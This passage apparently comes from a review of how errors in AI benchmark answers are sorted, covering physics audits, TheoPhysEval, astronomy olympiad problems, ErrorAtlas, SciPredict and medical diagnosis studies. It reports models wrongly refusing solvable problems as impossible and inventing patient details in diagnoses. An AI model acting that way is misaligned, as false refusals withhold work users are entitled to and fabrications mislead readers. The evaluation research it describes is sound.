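The second kind of failure was overlooking a case that the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question described a system of electrons on a grid, in which a quantity t sets how easily they hop from one site to the next. The model accepted the claim that the system is superconducting. In all four attempts, it missed that the question explicitly allowed t to be zero, in which case the electrons can't move between sites. They can still form pairs, which superconductivity requires, but pairs that can't move don't carry a current.

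The same thing happened in a CritPt challenge about particles that interact with light. Some of the quantities can be complex numbers, which have a phase as well as a size. All four attempts left out the phase, which can change the sign of the result. One attempt explicitly assumed real numbers. It was just as wrong, but a physicist reading it would have known what to check.

These failures resemble a partial answer that skips a qualifying sub-question, like the reply about lead that leaves out the magnetic field, but the question was worded differently. The question about hopping electrons asked whether a claim was true over the whole range of t, so overlooking one case made the answer wrong. If it had asked for which values of t the system is superconducting, an answer covering only values above zero might have earned partial credit.

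People who write reference answers also add conditions that aren't in the question. In one UGPhysics question, a spring-like force pulls a particle back towards its resting position while friction slows it down. The question asks whether, from some starting conditions, the particle could return faster with less than the "critical" amount of friction. The reference answer was no. The model answered yes, and the reviewer agreed with the model. Critical friction gives the fastest return without overshooting, but the question hadn't ruled out overshooting.

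In the third kind of failure, the model used a valid result where it didn't apply. One question involved a projectile that explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path as long as gravity is the only outside force. If all the fragments land at once, the mass-weighted average of their landing positions is therefore where the whole projectile would have landed. But if one fragment lands earlier, the ground stops it while the others are still moving, and the argument needs a further assumption. The model used this argument anyway in all four attempts.

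In another question, three attempts took an extra minus sign from a published paper. The paper's result was correct, but it was for a related quantity, and the sign doesn't apply to the one in the question. Checking the citation wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because the paper exists and does contain the minus sign. A reader would also have had to check which quantity the result was for.

In both cases, the model borrowed a result but missed a condition that the result requires and the question did not state. This failure is harder to detect than an ordinary partial answer. A reader can compare a reply with the question to see whether it mentions the magnetic field, but needs to know the physics to see that a centre-of-mass argument requires the fragments to land at the same time.

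These patterns are useful as a list of things to check, but we can't tell how common they are. Ansari and colleagues give two examples of each and don't say how many of the 45 questions fit each pattern or whether some fit none. They also don't describe how they sorted the questions, and all the answers came from one model.

### No label for "cannot be determined"

One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to travel from where it was emitted to a detector, and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds as possible answers. It gives no distance, speed or other measurement. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the answer could not be determined from the information given. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, so the grader marked the reply wrong.

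The auditors were correct under their rules to record a benchmark error. But that label describes only the question, and doesn't show that the model noticed what was missing. If the model had guessed 33 nanoseconds, it would have made a false commitment, but the grader would have accepted it and the auditors would never have seen it. An audit of rejected answers will tend to miss lucky guesses like this.

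The auditors would also have to count the opposite mistake, saying "I can't solve this" in reply to a sound question, as a model error, like a wrong calculation. The published counts don't show whether any of the 19 model errors were false abstentions of this kind.

The auditors could have solved both problems by adding a second label to each of the 194 benchmark errors, recording whether the model pointed out the defect, stated an assumption or answered as if nothing were wrong. Those cases would have made a good test of how a model handles faulty questions, since the defects were accidental.

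### Unpublished research calculations

The benchmark *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) avoids some of these faults. It contains 50 unpublished problems that specialists contributed from current research in theoretical physics. Most require adapting a known method to a new case, and a leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. To prevent grader errors like the one about the rope, the researchers put numbers into the formulas so that nearly every answer could be checked numerically.

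Five models worked on the problems with tools for calculation, once with web access and once without.

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra scored 98% at a cost of less than $3 per problem. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), by a co-author of the physics audit, reports that the same model had scored at most 32% on the uncorrected CritPt. The two tests contain different problems, so faulty marking can't explain the whole gap, but Chandra and colleagues thought their own problems looked more advanced on average than CritPt's.

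At first, Astra seemed to have made several more errors. Chandra and colleagues took these answers back to the experts and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected their solutions, Astra's answers were all correct. A team that trusted its reference answers would have counted these correct results as fabrications or miscalculations and published a lower score.

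However, Chandra and colleagues describe re-examining answers that differed from the experts' but not those that matched. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so an expert and a model could have arrived at the same wrong answer. Two of the prompts also left a convention unstated, the same defect as in the Kitaev question. For these, the researchers accepted answers under any convention the models had used.

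With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The prompt asked for a "differential equation" that produces a given curve and has no derivative of order greater than 1. The setter's equation stretched the usual meaning of "differential equation", because it contained derivatives of fractional order and a term that depended on the curve's value at an earlier time. Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem may seem unfair, but argue that researchers sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions in the same way.

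Without web access, Astra failed three more problems. It wrongly rejected two of them as impossible to solve, although it solved both when it could search the web. These false abstentions, which are misleading in the same way as the false denials in the NASA study, made up half of its four failures in that run. The score of 46 out of 50 does not distinguish them from wrong calculations, so readers can identify them only from the researchers' written account of the errors.

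Weaker models often applied valid results to problems they did not cover, as GPT-5.6-Sol had in the audit. For a problem about black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM found a paper on the five-dimensional version and used its formulas without adapting them. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake in a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, taking the particles' starting conditions from a related paper although the prompt specified different ones. It solved this problem correctly without web access, so finding the paper seems to have made its answer worse.

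Each model had only one run in each setting, so differences of a few problems mean little. The test also covers only problems that an expert had already posed clearly and solved. Sous reports, as do Chandra and colleagues, that models are much less dependable over a whole research project, where they may lose track of earlier work or fail to change direction. Both reports are based on experience rather than measurement.

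### Unfinished derivations in astronomy

A study of astronomy problems sorted errors by what had gone wrong in the solution. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, tested 14 models on problems from the USA's astronomy olympiad. From a selection of faulty answers, they drew four categories:

| Category | What went wrong |
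|---|---|
| Incomplete derivation | The model found the right concept or formula but didn't finish the reasoning or calculation |
| Numerical or unit error | The reasoning was plausible, but the algebra, units, constants or scale were wrong |
| Visual grounding | The model ignored or misread a figure |
| Context fragmentation | The model answered one part of a problem without using information or results from earlier parts |

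An incomplete derivation is a partial answer that gives the method but not the result. In the vacuum-diagram error, by contrast, the model completed every step but then combined the results incorrectly. A reader can see that an unfinished derivation needs more work, but the sum of reciprocals looks like a finished answer.

The astronomy categories describe the model's mistake in more detail than "model error" does, but none covers a defective question, a wrong reference answer or an admission of ignorance. It would make sense to use the two schemes together, first deciding whether the test was at fault and then recording how the model went wrong.

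Lama and colleagues labelled only some of the answers and don't report how often each fault occurred. They also told models to be concise and give "essential reasoning only", so some derivations may be incomplete because the models left out steps they could have supplied.

For the main scores, a model judge, GPT-5, gave each answer 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. GPT-5.5 had the highest average on the 204 problems without figures, 0.71. That could mean that 71% of its answers were correct and the rest wrong, or that 42% were correct and 58% partly correct. The published results don't show which is closer to the truth.

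The choice of judge also made a large difference for some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers, it gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same average as GPT-5 had given it. But the average for the small model GPT-OSS 20B rose from 0.33 to 0.49, and the two judges gave the same mark to only 61% of that model's answers. Lama and colleagues don't say whether the disagreements were mostly about partly correct answers, and no expert checked which judge was right.

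## Errors sorted by other models, and what caused them

Experts can sort a few hundred wrong answers by hand, but a large test produces far more. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put 326,100 medical questions to 172 models, for a total of about 56 million answers. Even if every model had matched the best one's accuracy of 82%, about ten million would have been wrong. Some researchers therefore use a language model to read the wrong answers and identify what went wrong in each. This is harder than marking, and the two judges in the astronomy study disagreed even on the marks for 39% of one model's answers.

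### A taxonomy from 7,000 wrong answers

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) automated the steps human reviewers follow, from open coding to finished categories. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is a general taxonomy they built with it. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, as the judge.

The judge examines one wrong answer at a time, along with the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It uses these to list what a correct answer needs, then notes how well the wrong answer meets each requirement, quoting the relevant words. Finally, it identifies the first major error, because later steps often go wrong as a result, and describes it in a short summary and a label of a few words.

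One question asked for all the positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. A small Gemini model found all three but gave only one as its final answer, and the judge labelled the error "Incomplete solution set". The model also stopped searching without trying 9 as the largest number. The judge noted this but based its label on the final answer, which seems right because trying 9 produces no further solutions.

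In the second stage, the judge groups the labels. It reads a batch of up to 500, with the number of times each occurs, and proposes up to 25 categories. It revises the categories as it reads more batches, checks the finished list for overlaps and assigns every label to one category. Then it repeats the process inside each category to make subcategories, down to three layers. For example, one answer about how John of Brienne became King of Jerusalem left out his marriage to Queen Maria. Its label was "Missing Historical Basis", which the judge placed under "Background Context Omission", then "Missing Contextual Details", then "Missing Required Element".

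The judge uses only the labels to assign answers to categories and doesn't reread the answers, so a badly worded label can put an error in the wrong category.

ErrorAtlas is based on a sample of about a tenth of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, including tests of medicine, mathematics, tables and computer code. Sorting roughly 7,000 wrong answers took about three hours and produced 17 categories. The table shows eight of them.

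| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Factual error | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% |
| Inappropriate refusal | 1.4% |

Omissions were the most common fault, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that researchers have paid them little attention. Many were partial answers. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient, tolcapone, but none of the 13 inactive ones. The 15.6% figure also includes empty replies and failures to repeat the prompt when told to. The share of omissions also depends on the tests. On three sets of difficult questions that mostly require reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), omissions made up 8% of the errors and logical errors 35%.

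Refusals are even harder to count. The "inappropriate refusal" category, which covers about 100 answers, should contain only false abstentions, but it includes a subcategory for the opposite fault, "Failure to Refuse Disallowed". The subcategory "Improper Content Filter Trigger" sounds like a refusal, and "Wrong Entity Absence Assumption" sounds like a false denial, but the judge put both under "false positive detection", a category for reporting errors that don't exist. Counting the false abstentions would require rereading the answers.

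None of the 17 categories covers a faulty question or reference answer. The judge can report that it found no error, but it is first told that the answer was labelled incorrect. In their audit, physicists traced most rejected answers to faults in the tests, so the judge may sometimes report a reasoning error in a correct answer.

### Checks on the sorting

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, check the diagnoses behind ErrorAtlas, and it accepted 89% of them. To check the categories, they had it choose between an error's assigned category and another picked at random. It chose the assigned one 92% of the time.

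Both tests are fairly easy to pass, because approving a fluent explanation is easier than finding the fault, and a random alternative category is often plainly wrong. For an arithmetic slip, for example, choosing between "computation error" and "inappropriate refusal" is trivial. Similar categories, such as "incomplete reasoning" and "missing required element", are harder to tell apart, but a random draw rarely pairs them.

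A more demanding check was to reword the judge's instructions and see whether its diagnosis changed. The researchers compared 100 pairs of labels by hand:

- In 45 pairs, the labels shared an idea, but one covered only part of the other.
- In 30 pairs, one label was more specific than the other.
- In 25 pairs, the labels named different errors.

In about a quarter of these cases, then, the stated cause depended on how the researchers had worded the instructions.

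The categories were more stable than the individual labels. When the researchers used a larger sample and reworded instructions, they recovered 88% of the original categories. With a smaller judge model and half the original sample, they recovered only about half, and "factual error" and "inappropriate refusal" were among those missing.

ErrorMap's main comparison with human sorting used MMLU-Pro, whose creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand. They attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution, which is encouraging, but two reviewers can report the same percentages and still disagree about many individual answers.

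### Predicting the results of experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge on a task that most experts also fail. It draws on 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025, to avoid results that might be in the models' training data. Each question describes how the researchers set up the experiment and what they measured, then asks for the result. The answer may be a choice from a list, an explanation, or a number that must fall within a range set by experts. The models could not search the web. Preparing the test took 7,380 hours of experts' time and cost $336,000.

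Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted between 14% and 26% of the results correctly. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, got about 20% right. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched the questions to the experts' specialities, but the match can't always have been close, because the specialities they list for quantum physics include zoology. True specialists might therefore have done better.

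The experts were much better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. Experts and models rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

An expert who answered only the questions they rated 5 would have made few mistakes, while a model doing the same would have gained almost nothing. The models did do better on questions that the experts considered feasible, so some results were easier to predict, but the models' own ratings did not identify them.

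The 80% figure must come from a fairly small part of the test. Experts' overall accuracy was no higher than 20%, so if they were right at least 5% of the time at every other rating, at most a fifth of their answers can have had the top rating.

A model judge sorted the models' wrong predictions into 16 types of error in five groups. A prediction could have more than one type.

| Group | Share of wrong predictions (average across models) | Common types |
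|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 87.4% | |
| Facts and extraction | 80.1% | Fabricated information (54.0%), contradicting facts (52.3%) |
| Scientific rigour | 47.9% | False certainty (43.6%) |
| Comprehension | 10.0% | |
| Format | Under 0.6% | |

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the models understood the questions but lacked the reasoning and factual grounding to answer them. But the first two shares add up to 167.5%, so at least two thirds of the wrong predictions had both kinds of fault, and the percentages don't show which fault caused the error.

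The label "fabricated information" is also hard to apply to a forecast. The models were supposed to answer without having seen the result, so any specific prediction would lack a source. A model that cites a finding from a nonexistent earlier study has fabricated information, whereas one that reasons from the set-up to the wrong result has only made a bad prediction.

The main article describes no expert check of these error labels. Sehwag and colleagues did have a second judge mark the free-form answers and found no significant difference in accuracy, but this does not show that the two judges would agree on why a prediction was wrong.

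### Physicians and model judges in medicine

Two medical studies show how sorting by physicians compares with sorting by models. The first, *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave seven models 67 difficult cases from printed Chinese casebooks. All the patients had stomach or bowel symptoms, and the team excluded cases it could find online. Each model received each case four times and had to list several possible diagnoses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists contained a correct or useful diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with an average of 30% for 22 experienced gastroenterologists. The physicians offered fewer diagnoses per case, 1.4 on average compared with Claude's 5.6.

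Two senior physicians sorted the 928 failed responses into five causes: refusing to answer, lacking knowledge, ignoring a key clue, misinterpreting a key clue, and inadequate reasoning. They disagreed on 77 responses (kappa = 0.859) and settled those by discussion. The 928 failures include repeated mistakes, because a model that missed the same diagnosis four times was counted four times.

Every case had a known diagnosis, so every refusal was a false abstention. If a model refused, Yang and colleagues resubmitted the case up to twice, so the count leaves out refusals that were later followed by an answer. The table shows the causes for the three strongest models and five of the gastroenterologists. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

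| | Lacking knowledge | Ignoring a clue | Misinterpreting a clue | Other causes, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 39.1% | 54.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 72.9% | 18.8% | 4.1% |
| Five gastroenterologists | 64.3% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 9.4% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that advanced models could make up for gaps in physicians' knowledge. They may be right, but the physicians' and models' mistakes were reviewed differently. The five gastroenterologists reviewed their own mistakes and could remember whether they had known about a disease, while the physicians who reviewed the models' mistakes had only the text. A model can write fluently about a disease without knowing the sign that would have identified it in this patient, and a reviewer might reasonably record that as a misinterpreted clue rather than a gap in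 knowledge.

Four other physicians, working in two pairs, checked all 1,876 responses for fabrication. They counted any invented detail of the patient's record, such as a symptom, test or medicine, but not a wrong diagnosis by itself. The two pairs agreed closely (kappa 0.906). They found fabrications in 685 responses (37%). The rate ranged from 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

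Models that fabricated more often tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.458. But the correlation is based on four rounds from each of only seven models, and each model's rounds were very similar, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.014 suggests.

Within each model, fabrication was barely related to wrong answers. Yang and colleagues measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if two yes-or-no features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. It ranged from 0 to 0.128 and was statistically significant only for GPT-3.5. With so many comparisons, that result may be due to chance. An invented symptom in a response is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong, and the details supporting a correct diagnosis may still be false.

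Bi and colleagues used model judges for their much larger test. Three models each sorted wrong answers into four categories, and the researchers recorded a category only if at least two of the judges agreed on it. The table gives the results for all the tested models and separately for those trained to reason at length before answering.

| Cause | All models | Reasoning models | General-purpose models |
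|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 38.2% | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| Reasoning failure | 29.4% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Hallucination | 21.7% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| Instruction error | 10.7% | 12.4% | 8.4% |

Two co-authors with clinical backgrounds reviewed 100 of the errors, and the judges' categories matched theirs in 87% of cases. If the co-authors and the judges each assigned every category at its overall rate, chance agreement would be about 29% and kappa about 0.82, not far below the kappa for the two physicians in the gastrointestinal study.

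That is a good result for an automatic method, but 100 cases are too few to show how well the judges did on each category. Bi and colleagues don't say how often all three judges disagreed, and those errors may have been the hardest to sort. It is also unclear how many errors the judges sorted. The article says they classified every incorrect response, which would be more than ten million, but elsewhere it mentions thousands. Bi and colleagues call the shares exploratory and say that readers shouldn't use them to estimate how common each fault is.

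One of the judges, Qwen3-235B, was also one of the models tested. It answered only 55% of the Chinese examination questions correctly, and nearly all the questions in the test were in Chinese. A model with that score may have trouble identifying which medical fact another model lacked.

Bi and colleagues suggest that training models to reason improves their factual grounding, because hallucinations make up a smaller share of reasoning models' errors than of other models' errors. However, knowledge gaps make up a larger share. Together the two categories account for 56% of reasoning models' errors and 64% of other models' errors, a much smaller difference than for hallucinations alone. The two labels overlap, like the similar pair in *LLMEval-Fair*, so some of the difference in hallucinations may depend on which label the judges preferred.

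The test marked answers as wrong if they reached the length limit before the model chose an option. The scheme has no category for these answers or for refusals, so the judges would have had to put both under one of the four causes.

### What "knowledge gap" can mean

To say that an answer shows a knowledge gap is to make a claim about what the model has stored, which a reviewer can't see in the text. Suppose someone asks a model at what temperature in degrees Celsius lead becomes superconducting. The right answer is about −266 °C (7.2 kelvin), but the model says −259 °C. There are at least four possible causes:

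- The model has no figure for lead and is guessing.
- It has learned a false figure, 14 kelvin, and converted it correctly.
- It knows that the figure is 7.2 kelvin but made a mistake in the conversion.
- It usually gives the right answer and slipped this time.

The wrong answer is the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Looking up the figure would fix the first two, using a calculator would fix the third, and asking again would probably fix the last.

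In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of errors by using a different set of questions for each cause, with 9,448 questions in all. They chose the questions so that, as far as possible, a model could fail each one in only one way.

| Cause | Questions | What the questions involve |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 2,078 | Recent events, invented things, private information and specialised facts |
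| Stored falsehood | 1,933 | Distorted facts, conflicting memories and easily confused names |
| Faulty reasoning | 2,995 | Mathematics, code and summaries, with the necessary information in the prompt |
| Failure to follow instructions | 2,442 | Length limits, required formats and forbidden words |

The test covered 24 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, losing 6% of the marks on missing knowledge, 14% on stored falsehoods, 20% on reasoning and 16% on instructions. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on missing knowledge (6% lost) but worse on reasoning (25%). Most models lost the most marks on reasoning.

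This design removes the need to guess an error's cause from the text of the answer, but a model can still fail a question for an unintended reason. The reasoning questions include mathematical olympiad problems, which a model may get wrong because it hasn't learned a theorem. The missing-knowledge questions include some from existing science tests, which a model could misread even if it has learned the relevant fact. Models also ranked fairly similarly on stored falsehoods and reasoning (a correlation of 0.68). This may mean only that better models tend to be better at both, but the two sets could also partly test the same ability.

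Wu and colleagues call every lost mark a hallucination, so an accurate summary that exceeds the length limit counts as one, and so does a true sentence containing a forbidden word. Their figures for instruction errors therefore don't measure how often a model fabricates.

The four scores show a model's general strengths and weaknesses, but they don't show why it got a particular question wrong. Finding the cause requires asking the model the same question again, either unchanged or with some help.

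### Asking again and supplying the fact

Repeating a question shows whether a model's error is consistent or occasional, which a reviewer can't tell from a single reply. In an early study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question from small open models and sorted the results by pattern. For some questions, a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. For others, it alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or gave more than ten different answers.

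A second test is to supply the relevant fact. The next table shows the expected results of both tests for the wrong answer about lead.

| Cause of "−259 °C" | Asked many times | Told that the figure is 7.2 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | Many different answers | Right |
| False figure | Mostly −259 °C | Right, if the model accepts the correction |
| Faulty conversion | Mostly wrong | Still wrong |
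| Slip | Mostly −266 °C | Right |

Neither test is conclusive alone. A false figure and a faulty conversion can both produce the same wrong answer every time, so a repeated answer doesn't show which one caused it. A model with no figure for lead may also keep guessing the same plausible number, which would look like a stored false figure. One right answer among 30 wrong ones might be a lucky guess.

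In a 2025 test, supplying the missing fact still left 12 of 20 sampled physics questions wrong. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. But for those 12 questions, "knowledge gap" was at best an incomplete explanation of the error.

If a model does better when given a fact, the result is also ambiguous, because a fact can help a model that already knows it. In SciPredict, experts wrote background notes for each experiment, which raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Sehwag and colleagues then turned the notes into direct questions and found that every model already knew more than 70% of the points. When they removed the points that each model knew, most models did worse than with the full notes.

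The models evidently had many of the relevant facts but sometimes used them only when someone pointed them out. Asking the models to write their own background notes didn't solve this and usually made their predictions less accurate. A judge could easily have blamed a failed prediction on a knowledge gap, although the model would have given the fact correctly if asked directly.
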